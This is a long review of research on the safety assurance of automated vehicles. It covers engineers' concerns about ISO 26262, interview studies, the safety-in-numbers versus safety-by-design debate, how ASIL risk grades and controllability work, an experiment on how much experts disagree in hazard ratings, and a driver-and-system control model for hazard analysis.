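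The concern about ISO 26262 also existed outside the workshop. A month earlier, Ward, Birch and Cousen (2017) had written in *Product Integrity Assurance Argument Framework for Vehicle Autonomy* that increasing autonomy raised issues beyond the scope of the standard's current edition, including misunderstandings between people and machines and the need for systems to keep working after a fault. They had some connection to the workshop's organisers, because Birch and Monkhouse had written together on safety cases in 2013. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, described the standard's relevance to highly automated vehicles as the subject of "a controversial debate". That suggests the workshop's participants were on one side of an unresolved debate.

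Judging whether the worries were well founded requires other kinds of evidence. Anyone can read ISO 26262 to check its assumptions about drivers. To find out whether hazard analysis becomes less reliable as systems grow more complex, researchers would have to give the same hazards to several groups and compare their ratings. At the workshop that Automotive IQ advertised, different groups of experts were to rate one hazard of an automated system, first using their own judgement and then using a set of rules, so that the researchers could see how far the groups disagreed. The organisers started from the view that hazard analysis already had reliability and validity problems in several industries. If they were right, automation is adding to an existing weakness.

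Engineers were still raising the problem years later, sometimes for different reasons. *Controllability and Driving Automation*, a 2025 SAE paper, describes the problem for companies whose components have nothing to do with automated driving. When such a component goes into an automated vehicle, it may have to meet much stricter requirements even though it works and fails exactly as before, which raises costs and makes it harder to reuse. The paper attributes this to a method of classifying risk that does not account for automation. In June 2026, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, proposed extending controllability to the system's own fallback and to how well people outside the vehicle can predict what it will do. Participants at the 2017 workshop had made a similar suggestion.

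## Do other studies of engineers find the same concerns?

The participants in the 2017 workshop all came from one conference and worked mainly on functional safety. Between 2015 and 2024, other researchers put similar questions to test engineers, software developers, regulators and specialists in human behaviour. Many shared the workshop participants' worries about the number of driving situations, software that learns from data, and standards written for simpler cars. In the interviews, however, some developers thought that good enough statistics could show a car to be safe even if nobody could explain its decisions, a disagreement that is harder to see in a room of safety engineers.

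### Too many situations to test

*Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles* (Knauss, Schröder and colleagues, 2017) is based on four focus groups held in Sweden in late 2015 and interviews with 15 people from five countries in 2016. These took place before the workshop, so it could not have influenced them. The 26 participants worked for car makers, suppliers, research institutes, universities and a test track. The researchers asked them how they tested active safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking, and how testing would have to change for vehicles at Levels 3 to 5.

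Engineers took most of their test scenarios from accident records. They picked a common type of crash, such as running into the car ahead, and recreated it on a track with a robot driving the test car and a soft dummy as the other vehicle. A short list of tests may be enough for emergency braking, which only has to help in certain kinds of crash, but an automated driving system has to handle the whole journey. Accident records also describe crashes involving human drivers, and a car without a driver may crash in other ways. One participant thought it "almost impossible to think about all possible traffic scenarios".

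The participants talked about simulation more than anything else. A computer can run many tests at once, day and night, and repeat a complicated scene exactly. But a simulated camera has to make the same mistakes in rain and fog as a real one, and participants could not say how detailed the simulated world had to be. They also wondered whether the authorities would certify a car based on simulated tests.

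Like the workshop's participants, they worried about handing control back to a person, and they wanted to test whether a car could reach a safe state if nobody took over. They also noted that the right behaviour depends on the level of automation. A car with a driver should brake as late as possible to give the driver a chance to react, whereas a fully automated car should brake early for its passengers' comfort. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a braking function tested in one car will suit the other.

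Knauss and colleagues invited only their own contacts, and 15 of the 25 people they approached for interviews agreed. They took notes instead of recording because companies were nervous about the subject. They identified 13 challenges, each raised by at least seven participants. A second researcher, working on a fifth of the material, found the same 13 and two other topics. Nobody brought up cybersecurity, which surprised the researchers, but a concern's absence from a study like this is only weak evidence that engineers do not have it.

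For the project Driverless Futures?, the social scientist Stilgoe and a small team interviewed 50 developers, researchers and policymakers in Britain, the United States and Europe between 2019 and 2021. Engineers described balloons, ducks, wheelchairs and kangaroos that their cars' sensors had detected but their software could not interpret. More driving improved the software but also turned up more of these rare cases. One developer said that getting the technology to work 80% of the time was easy, but that the last 2% was "really hard" and the last 0.2% harder still.

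### Requirements that are hard to write

Habibullah, Gay and colleagues interviewed people who build perception software, which uses cameras, radar and other sensors to work out what is around the car. They held seven group interviews with 19 specialists from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. Seventeen of the 19 talked about breaking requirements down into smaller ones, which is much harder when software learns from data.

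Engineers ordinarily break a broad requirement into narrower ones for each part. If a car must not hit pedestrians, for example, an engineer might work out how far away the camera has to detect them. If the software learns from examples, the engineer also has to decide which pictures it needs and how precisely people must outline the pedestrians in them. One interviewee could estimate the accuracy a function needed, but could not tell from this how precise the outlines had to be. Another said it was "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". That interviewee's team began with a rough set of requirements and used tests to find out how the car ought to behave.

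This is a sensible way to develop a car, but it creates a problem for the safety case. If engineers adjust a requirement to match what they have seen in tests, passing the same tests is poor evidence that the requirement is right.

The labels on the pictures can also be wrong. The interviewees thought that labelers probably make more mistakes with pictures taken on rainy nights, and said that labelers disagree about which lane a car is in halfway through a lane change. Labels are often least consistent for rare situations, which also have the fewest pictures to learn from.

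Some interviewees had to trust other companies' products, a problem the workshop's participants had complained about. One had asked suppliers of satellite positioning for a study showing that their product met a particular safety grade but never received one, so choosing a supplier meant taking "a leap of faith".

At least one of Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees thought ISO 26262 insufficient for machine-learning software. An earlier interview study, *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018), concluded that the standard needed three changes before engineers could follow it for such software. But engineers who agree that the standard fits badly may disagree about why. Another interviewee in Habibullah and colleagues' study objected to its expectation that a product should always be correct, since even ordinary electronics are not always correct.

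### Knowledge about people that does not reach developers

The 2017 participants wanted hazard analysis to consider drivers and other road users more. *Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why a company may fail to do this even when it employs people with the right knowledge. The researchers interviewed ten professionals in the Swedish car industry, about half of them specialists in human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limits affect the way they use a system.

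Most interviewees said that these specialists rarely or never spoke directly to the developers. The companies had divided the work among small teams that made their own decisions in cycles too short for a careful study with human subjects, and they did not have enough specialists for every team. The specialists mostly worked on displays and controls, but some of the most important requirements concern the driving itself. For example, one specialist said that a car should not surprise other road users, and admitted that the company was not yet good at managing such requirements.

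The researchers had not planned to ask about this way of organising work, but their interviewees kept bringing it up. That makes it stronger evidence than a theme the organisers had just briefed participants on, as happened with controllability in 2017.

One safety engineer in the study thought that tests and simulations were "troublesome when attempting to make an argument for completeness" and suggested arguing from requirements instead. That is reasonable in principle, but Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees said they could not write complete requirements. An engineer with incomplete requirements cannot rely on tests alone or on requirements alone.

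### Cars that change after approval

Car makers can change a car's software long after selling the car, and some software could keep learning while the car is in use. Ballingall, Sarvi and Sweatman (2023), in *Safety assurance for automated driving systems that can adapt using machine learning*, interviewed experts from regulators and industry about how to assure such systems. They found strong support for requiring developers to produce a safety case, and operators to maintain a safety management plan for as long as the system is in use.

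The experts also strongly supported letting a system change its own driving, provided it stayed within boundaries approved beforehand. They were divided on whether a person should oversee the changes. They doubted that regulators could build and keep the necessary expertise, or that anyone could describe the boundaries well enough.

The boundaries are difficult to set. Suppose a regulator lets a car adjust how long it waits at junctions, up to some limit. A shorter wait may be harmless at an open crossroads but dangerous where a hedge hides approaching cyclists. The regulator would have to foresee such hazards or require the car to recognise places where it should not apply what it has learned.

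These experts were more open to cars that learn than the testers in Knauss and colleagues' study, who worried that a car might learn to pass tests on the track without improving elsewhere. But the two groups were made up of different people answering different questions, so the studies do not show that opinion in the industry has shifted.

*Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop held in Kraków in June 2024. Its 30 participants came from 23 organisations in 11 countries and worked on ships, robots and energy as well as cars. They thought assurance had to continue throughout a system's working life, with operators learning from near misses, for example, and running thorough automated tests before sending out a software update. They also worried that people who supervise machines remotely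 would lose the skills they need to step in.

The mix of industries allowed a comparison between warehouse robots and automated vehicles. Companies had introduced mobile robots into warehouses quickly because the surroundings are controlled and the tasks well defined. Even there, robots often stop when a person comes near, which disrupts the work. A car that stopped whenever a person came near would make little progress in a city. The participants thought that automated vehicles needed more comprehensive safety measures than they had, because the vehicles share public roads with people who behave unpredictably.

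Zoox, an American robotaxi company, presented its approach to safety at the workshop, so participants heard from a developer as well as its critics. However, the organisers published only a general summary, with no count of how many people held each view.

### Expecting fewer crashes but wanting more work

People can doubt that automated cars are ready for public roads and still expect them to reduce crashes. For *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2021), Rezaei and Caulfield surveyed 185 transport professionals in 2019 about Level 5 cars. About 68% expected these cars to reduce crashes, and 18% expected an increase. Yet 106 respondents (57%) thought the cars needed a lot more investigation and preparation before they went on public roads, including 76 who expected fewer crashes.

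Asked about technical problems, 131 of the 185 respondents chose the risk that a car would misunderstand the people, animals or objects around it, and 96 chose sensor failure. Ninety-six preferred a car with a steering wheel and some manual controls, and 83 preferred one without.

Rezaei and Caulfield also concluded that crashes might stay as severe or become more severe. Their own figures give this little support. Only 15% of respondents expected more severe crashes, while 62% expected less severe ones, and all were giving opinions about a kind of car that nobody had built.

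The respondents worked in transport fields such as planning, modelling and policy, and many were not experts on automated vehicles. The researchers sent about 5,000 invitations and received 301 replies, then removed incomplete replies and those from people outside the field. People with a particular interest in self-driving cars may have been more likely to answer. The survey is better evidence that the two opinions are compatible than of how common they are in the profession.

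### Which concerns recur

The table compares the main concerns in the interview studies and the two workshops. It leaves out the survey, because its respondents chose from a fixed list of answers. A dash means only that the concern was not prominent in the published findings.

| Concern | 2017 workshop | Knauss and colleagues | Stilgoe | Ballingall and colleagues | Habibullah and colleagues | Muhammad and colleagues | Morozov and colleagues |
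|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many situations to test or specify | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learned software is hard to check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Existing standards or rules do not fit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| How people and the vehicle interact | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Reliance on roads, maps or other companies' systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
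| Changes after approval | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Quality of training data | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – |

The first three concerns recur most widely, and people in different jobs raised them. People who build perception software doubted that a specification could be complete, for much the same reasons as functional safety experts, and had met the problem in their own work.

Some of the workshop's other concerns have faded. In 2015 and 2016, testers expected cars to depend heavily on messages from other cars and the roadside. Later interviewees talked more about maps, satellite positioning and suppliers' components. Controllability, a term from functional safety, is not among Knauss and colleagues' 13 challenges or Habibullah and colleagues' eight themes, but testers expressed a similar worry when they asked whether a person could take over in time.

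Label quality, the risks of software updates and the shortage of human factors specialists have become more prominent concerns. Each came up once companies had real systems to build and maintain, whereas the 2017 participants were mostly discussing cars that did not yet exist.

The studies are less independent of each other than they may appear in the table. Alessia Knauss, who led the study of testing, also worked on the studies of perception and human factors, and all three drew heavily on Swedish companies. The researchers mostly recruited people they knew or people earlier interviewees suggested. They also asked about challenges or how practice would have to change, which encourages people to talk about problems.

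As with the 2017 workshop, such samples cannot show what share of engineers holds a view, but others can check the engineers' explanations. For example, an engineer might explain why a safety requirement does not determine how precisely someone must outline a pedestrian. Whether that explanation is correct does not depend on how many colleagues agree.

The timing of the interviews is a bigger limitation. Apart from the 2024 workshop, the studies drew mostly on material from before driverless taxis became a large business, and they include few people from the companies that now run them. Safety engineers at those companies may since have solved some of these problems or discovered worse ones, and they have commercial reasons not to disclose either.

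### Safety in numbers and safety by design

Stilgoe identified two ways of thinking about safety in the interviews and companies' public statements, and called them "safety-in-numbers" and "safety-by-design". They differ on what kind of evidence should persuade someone that a car is safe.

Safety-in-numbers starts from the deaths that human drivers cause. If a computer drives better than a person, it will prevent some of those deaths, so the developer's task is to improve the system and measure its performance. When Google began its project in 2009, it promised engineers large bonuses if their cars covered 101,000 miles by themselves. In 2020 a senior Tesla engineer announced that customers had driven 3 billion miles on Autopilot, although Autopilot was a driver assistance feature.

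A leading artificial intelligence researcher told Stilgoe that self-driving cars would become three, then five, then ten times safer than human drivers. "It's a matter of statistics", the researcher said, predicting that governments would eventually make the cars compulsory. An investor made a similar forecast using disengagements, when the system fails and a person has to take over. The investor expected that in about 15 years there would be one disengagement per hundred million miles, roughly the distance Americans drive per fatal crash, and thought the cars would then have to become safer still.

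Other interviewees thought such figures hid too much. A manager at a large car company said that a hundred miles along a simple, straight road was "insignificant". A researcher pointed out that a hundred million miles in the Nevada desert "doesn't help me if I'm going to use it in London". Even miles on the right streets pose a statistical problem, because fatal crashes are so rare.

Safety-by-design starts from the danger the car itself presents. Stilgoe found this outlook mainly among engineers with experience of hardware, requirements or the assurance of other complex systems. They wanted to know how the car worked, what would happen when a part failed and who would be responsible. One doubted risk estimates for systems whose design nobody understood and asked, "how do you know that number's right?" Another asked what would replace a roadside transmitter when it failed.

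The same engineer was wary of simulation. "You've closed the world to build the simulation", the engineer said, and something left out might matter on a real road. A simulation without loose dogs, for example, cannot show what a car will do when a dog runs into the street.

One engineer, who insisted that "engineering is pure responsibility", wanted a named person in the company to sign off each system. The engineer argued that this person could not sign off a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples, because a car's software had to be "100% deterministic". This argument combines two requirements. The first is determinism, which means that a system always gives the same output for the same input. A trained neural network can do that even when nobody can explain the output. The second requirement is the engineer's stronger point: whoever signs needs some reason to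 expect the system to behave well in untested situations.

The engineer also predicted, wrongly, that a single neural network running from the cameras to the steering wheel would "never happen on public roads". Tesla describes its driving software this way and now carries passengers in Texas with nobody at the wheel. But outsiders cannot tell from a company's decision to operate such a car what evidence supported it.

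Another safety engineer criticised early safety cases for collecting only arguments that a car was safe. The engineer wanted developers to assume the car would kill someone and look for every way it could. Both approaches can produce documents of the same length and format, but an engineer rewarded for finding faults is more likely to notice an inconvenient one.

Stilgoe did not count how many interviewees took each side, and some agreed with parts of both. The manager who dismissed easy miles, for example, also thought a machine could avoid a human driver's "faulty decision making". The two outlooks are therefore better understood as ways of arguing than as separate groups of engineers.

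### Vaccines, Windows and other replies

Developers who use machine learning answered these criticisms. A specialist at a self-driving start-up compared neural networks to vaccines: "Vaccines are not deterministic. You don't understand them. There is no transparency." The specialist argued that people accept vaccines because statistics show they do more good than harm.

Scientists understand more about vaccines than this suggests, but the comparison has some force because regulators do rely heavily on trial results. Requiring engineers to explain every decision could keep a car off the road even if it would save many lives. The comparison also sets a demanding standard, because before approving a vaccine, regulators usually expect a trial comparing people who received it with similar people who did not. The vaccine stays the same during the trial, and the regulator examines the results before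 millions of people receive it. A self-driving car may get new software every few weeks and move to a new city, and its developer often chooses which results to publish.

Pedestrians also cannot opt out of meeting driverless cars, as most people can opt out of a vaccine. A member of the public made a related point at one of the British government's workshops on self-driving vehicles, which Stilgoe helped to run in 2018 and 2019. This participant accepted that developers would learn from accidents but did not want their own family to be the one "on the back of which the learning happens".

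Another advocate of machine learning pointed out that no single person can fully explain the millions of lines of code in Microsoft Windows, and wanted engineers to concentrate on the tests, whether or not a human could read the software. The comparison is fair in that conventional software isn't transparent either, but it is a weaker answer to an engineer who wants to limit the damage when software goes wrong. A programmer can often isolate and correct a faulty part of Windows, while finding and correcting the cause of one bad decision in a neural network is much harder.

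Some developers thought the demand for proof had come too early. One complained about companies that offered digital driving tests and certificates before the technology worked, and said, "We don't have anything for them to test yet." This objection was more reasonable around 2020 than it is now, when several companies carry paying passengers. Even then, engineers who wait until a car works may find that its design makes the necessary evidence hard to collect.

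### Knowledge, interests and ideas of proof

Each side thought the other lacked relevant knowledge. A safety engineer said that many people working on artificial intelligence "don't understand a lot of standard safety engineering". A researcher who had put self-driving software into real vehicles seemed to agree. The researcher had found that some common claims about machine learning were untrue, that collecting more data was harder than people assumed, and that a useful simulation needed good data first.

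Safety engineers can be wrong about machine learning too, as the failed prediction about neural networks shows, but lack of knowledge cannot explain the whole disagreement. The specialists Habibullah and colleagues interviewed worked on learned software and still found it hard to specify and verify. This fits the sociologist MacKenzie's idea, which Stilgoe used as a starting point, that the people closest to a technology often see its uncertainties most clearly.

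Professional interests also matter. Start-ups need investors, so they have a reason to present safety as nearly solved, while safety engineers' skills are worth more if the problem remains difficult. According to Stilgoe, developers suspected safety specialists of defending their established position. One engineer retorted that start-ups had nothing to lose and "only have to win venture capital". Academics have an interest too, since a list of unsolved problems helps justify research funding.

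These motives may affect what people emphasise, but they don't show who is right. Some interviewees also spoke against their employers' apparent interests, such as the perception developers who described weaknesses in the systems they were building. Rezaei and Caulfield found no statistically significant difference between academics and private sector respondents in their overall opinion of self-driving cars. This comparison is only a rough test, because the private sector respondents were transport professionals of all kinds and few of them stood to profit from selling robotaxis.

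Different ideas of proof explain more of the disagreement. Someone who thinks in terms of safety-in-numbers considers a car safe if it does well in enough representative tests. A safety-by-design engineer also wants reasons to believe that the result will hold when the road, the software or the traffic changes. They could draw different conclusions from the same million miles without a crash, and more information about those miles might not bring them to agree.

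Conventional safety engineering does not always provide such reasons. Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018), in *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*, surveyed 124 safety practitioners from several industries and found that their decisions depended mainly on expert opinion and experience from earlier projects. A machine-learning developer could fairly ask why an expert's opinion should count for more than a large set of test results. The expert could reply that such judgment has worked for other systems, but that is less reassuring when no earlier project resembles the new one.

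The two sides come closest when they discuss how to choose the tests. An artificial intelligence researcher told Stilgoe that a car might earn approval by driving a billion simulated miles with fewer than ten accidents, even if nobody could interpret its software, but only "as long as we have confidence in the test, which we don't yet". A developer said that because engineers cannot test every combination of events, they have to understand how the car interprets its surroundings and makes decisions before they can tell whether their tests cover enough.

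## Why does the usual risk rating depend on a driver?

The engineers at the 2017 workshop thought they could not apply controllability unchanged to automated vehicles. This complaint is easier to check than most because ISO 26262 sets out how engineers combine three ratings into a safety grade. They can still calculate a grade for a car with nobody driving, but the controllability rating loses most of its meaning.

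### From three ratings to one grade

Engineers rate each hazard in each driving situation for severity, exposure and controllability. The table gives the classes from the standard's first edition, as set out in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017), which also tests how consistently experts use them.

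| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can usually avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, probably survivable | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can usually avoid harm |
| 3 | Injuries that may well be fatal | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can usually avoid harm |
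| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

Schildbach gives a quick way to find the grade. If any of the three numbers is zero, ordinary quality management is enough. Otherwise the engineer adds them up. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A total below 7 needs only quality management.

Suppose a fault makes a car brake hard on a motorway with traffic close behind. A crash could kill someone, so severity is 3. If the car uses motorways on almost every trip, exposure is 4. These add up to 7, and the grade then depends on controllability. If at least 99% of people could avoid the crash, controllability adds 1, so the total is 8 and the grade is B. If only 90% to 99% could, the grade is C, and if fewer than 90% could, it is D.

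In a thousand such events, up to 10 would end in harm at C1, up to 100 at C2 and more than 100 at C3. The higher grade compensates by requiring engineers to do more to prevent the fault. According to Schildbach, the target for hardware behind a grade B or C requirement is no more than about one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, or one in 100 million for grade D. Testing also becomes stricter. The standard recommends injecting faults into software units at every grade, but "highly" recommends it only at D.

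### What the driver contributes

Monkhouse traces controllability in the car industry to DRIVE, a set of European research projects in the early 1990s. Almost any fault, from a failed windscreen wiper to a failed brake, can lead to a fatal crash if the circumstances are bad enough. Controllability gave engineers a way to separate faults that most drivers would cope with from faults that they would not.

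Some evidence suggested that engineers could judge this. In a later project called CAST, researchers simulated several vehicle hazards, and the results agreed with estimates made beforehand at a desk. Engineers also had long experience of how drivers react, because cars had changed slowly and the steering wheel and pedals had hardly changed in a century.

Controllability is also the rating engineers can influence most. They can seldom make a motorway crash less severe or stop people using motorways, but they can limit a fault's effects so that a driver can handle them. Monkhouse gives the example of an engine controller that must not exceed the acceleration the driver has requested by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second. If it does, a monitor cuts the engine's power, and the driver brakes if necessary.

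Monkhouse identifies three assumptions behind this approach. The first is that the driver is always in control of the vehicle and responsible for it, as the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires. The second is that the driver is aware of the surroundings and of what the car is doing. The third is that a faulty system can switch itself off and leave the car in a safe state. All three are reasonable for an engine controller in an ordinary car.

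### The same fault with nobody driving

If the car that brakes on the motorway has no driver, nobody inside can press the accelerator to cancel the braking or steer onto the hard shoulder. An engineer who thinks of controllability as the driver's ability to cope has to choose C3, which makes the grade D. Every other fault in the car would have to be rated C3 too.

As a result, controllability no longer distinguishes between hazards. One fault might let a car drift slowly towards the edge of its lane, while another might jerk it there. Either could kill someone. In an ordinary car, most drivers would correct the drift but many would not react to the jerk in time, so the second fault would get a higher grade. In a car without a driver, both faults are C3, so engineers can't use the grade to decide which to deal with first.

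Many more hazards also need an ASIL when they are harder to control. Leaving out the zero classes, severity and exposure can combine in 12 ways. Only three of these combinations receive an ASIL when controllability is C1, compared with six at C2 and nine at C3.

But the definition of controllability also covers other people at risk, and in the braking example the driver behind is best placed to prevent a crash. An engineer who chooses C3 only because the driver's seat is empty ignores the driver behind. Including that driver is difficult because the engineer has to estimate how closely people follow automated cars, how quickly they notice unexpected braking, and whether another automated system is driving the car behind. Becker and colleagues found no public statistics on controllability even for ordinary cars, so these estimates would be largely guesswork.

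Hazard definitions also depend on a driver. "Unintended acceleration" means more acceleration than the driver asked for, but in a driverless car nobody asks for acceleration. Engineers at Oxbotica, a British developer of self-driving software, told Monkhouse that such definitions did not suit automated driving. Monkhouse suggests describing hazards as behaviour that someone outside the vehicle could observe, such as failing to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

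Even exposure needs reassessing, because its classes are based on how often a driver meets a situation. Suppose someone who drives for an hour a day meets black ice three times a year, which is class E2. A robotaxi driving the same roads for 16 hours a day might meet it 48 times a year, or almost once a week, which is E3. Engineers can correct for this fairly easily because they can measure how much a robotaxi drives, but it is much harder to measure how well people would cope with a fault that has never happened.

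### When someone is present but not driving

In shared driving, engineers have to estimate how well the driver will respond after spending half an hour watching a machine drive.

Research has found that people are worse at monitoring an automated task than at doing it themselves. *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, 2020) cites research suggesting that drivers look less far ahead when the car controls the steering than when it controls only the speed. Drivers who have stopped paying attention also respond more slowly, and may steer too hard or erratically when they take the wheel. Engineers therefore have to allow for wrong responses as well as late ones.

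At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 30 metres every second, so a driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and act will cover about 150 metres in that time. That may be soon enough on an empty road but far too late when a lorry has stopped ahead. Monkhouse points out that dense traffic may also increase the time needed, because the driver has more to take in. A single controllability class for "motorway driving" does not capture these differences. Engineers could rate attentive and inattentive drivers separately, but they would then need to know how often drivers are inattentive.

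Mode confusion adds another difficulty. Monkhouse describes a driver who notices an object far ahead, feels the steering wheel move, and assumes the car is steering around the object, when it is only keeping to the centre of the lane. In another case, the driver accidentally nudges the wheel, and the system treats this as a request to switch off. For a moment neither the driver nor the system is steering, even though no component has failed.

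Experience with one car may not help in another. Monkhouse and colleagues looked at Audi's marketing for two models with traffic jam assist and found that the Q7 could follow a queue around a stranded vehicle but the Q2 could not. Someone who learned the feature in a Q7 could reasonably expect a Q2 to do the same.

These problems explain why many of the workshop's participants opposed handing control back to the driver when safety depends on the handover. An urgent request to take over is most likely in a situation the car cannot handle, when the driver has had the least time to prepare. Monkhouse also notes a contradiction in the industry, where companies justify automation by pointing to drivers' mistakes while safety engineers count on drivers to prevent faults from becoming accidents.

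Designers can provide a fallback for drivers who do not respond. Monkhouse and colleagues describe a Level 3 traffic jam system that switches on the hazard lights and stops in its lane if it cannot confirm that the driver has taken over. This is better than carrying on blindly, but a car stopped in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Avoiding harm then depends on other drivers, and the engineer still has to estimate how they will react.

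### How much experts disagree

This would matter less if experienced engineers tended to make the same estimates. Khastgir and colleagues tested whether they do with 12 experts from Europe and North America, eight of whom had taken part in international committee discussions about ISO 26262. They worked in three groups of four and rated hazards of a "pod", a small driverless vehicle with a top speed of 25 kilometres an hour. It had an emergency stop button but no steering wheel, pedals or trained safety driver.

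Every group rated the same two events in each of four rounds: the pod running into a pedestrian or cyclist, and the pod braking when it should not have. The researchers changed the groups' members after the first and third rounds, and handed out rating rules after the second. "QM" in the table stands for ordinary quality management.

| Round | Rules | Pod hits pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unexpectedly |
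|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different grades | Three different grades |
| 4 | Yes | No agreement | A, A and A |

In the second round, one group thought that hitting a pedestrian needed only quality management, while the other two graded it C. That difference could affect how thoroughly a company tests the software. Khastgir and colleagues also noted that high grades cost money, so companies have a reason to prefer low ones. When experts disagree this much, a company can probably find a reasonable argument for the cheaper grade.

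The rules were meant to replace judgement with measurements. They based severity on the speeds of the pod and whatever it hit, and controllability on the pod's speed, its emergency braking, the distance to the obstacle and the time left before a collision. This changed the meaning of controllability, because the standard defines it by whether people can avoid harm, while most of these measurements describe what the pod can do.

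Agreement got worse from the second round to the third, which is the most direct test of the rules because the groups had the same members in both. It improved in the fourth round, when all three groups graded unexpected braking A, but by then the participants had discussed the same events three times and changed tables again. No other set of experts did four rounds without the rules, so it is impossible to know how much the rules helped.

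Even the agreement in the last round was partly a coincidence. Two groups rated the severity of unexpected braking S1 and the third rated it S2. Grade A requires a total of exactly 7, so the third group must have rated exposure or controllability lower than the others did.

Khastgir and colleagues gave no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose the highest class. But for the collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, exposure ratings varied more than ratings of severity or controllability. One group said that experts from different cultures had different ideas of severity and exposure. Participants also filled gaps in the shortened rules with their own assumptions, for instance about the type of collision. Controllability ratings varied more when participants used the rules than when they didn't.

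Better rules might produce more agreement, and the researchers planned to revise theirs. But experts can agree on a wrong answer. One set of rules covered a pod with fairly strong brakes, moving at less than 11 kilometres an hour and more than six metres from an obstacle. It rated the pod as more controllable with one to two seconds left before a collision than with more than two. It is hard to see why more time should make a crash harder to avoid. The researchers had told participants not to question whether the rules were valid, and left that for later work.

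The experiment involved only 12 people and two hazards, too few to show how large such disagreements usually are. But it suffices to show that committee-level expertise is not enough to prevent them, at least when the vehicle has no driver and the experts get only a brief description. It cannot show whether the experts would have agreed more about a conventional car, because it did not include one.

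### A model with two drivers

Monkhouse tried to improve an earlier step in the process, in which engineers look for the causes of hazards. Monkhouse took the diagram of the driver's control loop from the 2017 workshop and first split the driver into a human half and a machine half. This made the diagram more complicated but also showed how differently humans and machines perceive the road. That observation led to the enhanced vehicle control model.

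The model divides driving into three levels, which Monkhouse took from Michon's 1985 account of driver behaviour. The strategy level covers choices such as the route, which the driver can make over a long period. The manoeuvring level covers tasks that take a few seconds, such as following another car or crossing a junction. At the control level, the driver or system makes rapid adjustments to the steering, brakes and accelerator. At any level, the driver or the system can do a task alone, or they can share it.

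Below these levels in the model, the actuators turn commands into forces at the tyres, and the car moves. The driver and the system each sense the result and use it to build a picture of the situation. An "error" block compares this picture with new information. If they differ too much, the driver or system may change plans. For example, when a car starts to cut in from the next lane, an attentive driver may notice and brake early, while adaptive cruise control may not react until the car is well into the lane. The driver might take over unnecessarily, or trust the system for too long.

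Monkhouse used the model to find hazards by adapting systems-theoretic process analysis, a general method for finding unsafe commands in a system. The main example is Alfa Romeo's Highway Assist, a Level 2 feature that controls speed and keeps the car in its lane on motorways.

In the first step, analysts list the possible losses and hazards, then the driving tasks the feature involves. For each task, they record who does it, who monitors it and who is responsible for keeping it safe. Highway Assist keeps the car in its lane and follows the vehicle ahead. The driver is mainly responsible for avoiding obstacles, deciding who has right of way and judging whether conditions are suitable for the feature.

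In the second step, the analysts use the model to draw the tasks and commands, and mark the commands that both the driver and the system can influence. In this example, those commands are steering and changes of speed. The analysts concentrate on these instead of examining every signal in the car.

In the third step, they ask how each shared command could be unsafe. It might be missing, present when it should not be, badly timed, or too long or too short. They also consider what happens when two tasks conflict. Monkhouse listed 18 unsafe commands for Highway Assist. In one, the driver steers around something that has fallen off a lorry while the system steers back towards the centre of the lane.

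In the fourth step, the analysts look for ways these commands could come about. They consider failures in the system and the car's response, as they would for any machine, but also what the driver believes is happening and how long a decision takes. If the car brakes too late after prompting the driver to take over, the driver may have been startled by a prompt they had never received before, or bright sunlight may have made the warning impossible to read.

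The analysts then write requirements to prevent each scenario. To keep a driver from switching the system off by accidentally nudging the wheel, Monkhouse proposed specifying how hard and how long someone must turn it to cancel the system. Another requirement was that the driver should always know whether the system is steering. The results can go into a safety case, an argument that the analysts found the hazards of shared control, that requirements address them and that tests confirm the car's behaviour.

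The method helps engineers find out why a driver might fail to control a hazard and change the design accordingly. It does not give them a better controllability rating, and they still have to decide how much risk remains.

### What the case studies found

Monkhouse and colleagues first tried the model in a 2020 paper, on adaptive cruise control (with and without lane centring) and traffic jam assist. They used an existing list of driving tasks written for manual driving. It did not include using the automation appropriately or monitoring it, which drivers of automated cars have to do. In the thesis, Monkhouse added an analysis method and a way to represent the time people take to act, both of which the paper lacked.

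For Highway Assist, Monkhouse compared the results with an American study of lane centring by Becker and colleagues. Their diagram contained more than 20 commands, while Monkhouse's had nine and needed close analysis of only two. Monkhouse also found that a system might follow old, erased lane markings through roadworks, a hazard missing from the American study. But Becker and colleagues had deliberately left out hazards that did not involve malfunctions, and Monkhouse acknowledged that long industry experience might explain the discovery just as well as the new method. The comparison therefore could not show that the method finds hazards that others miss.

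Monkhouse also analysed automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature, using the United Nations regulation that governs it. The regulation has at least 19 clauses about transferring control and five about the driver's availability and awareness. Many of the 17 unsafe commands in the analysis involved familiar problems, such as out-of-date maps. The effect of traffic on how long a driver needs to take over was new to Monkhouse, and led to the suggestion that the car should allow more time for a handover in difficult conditions.

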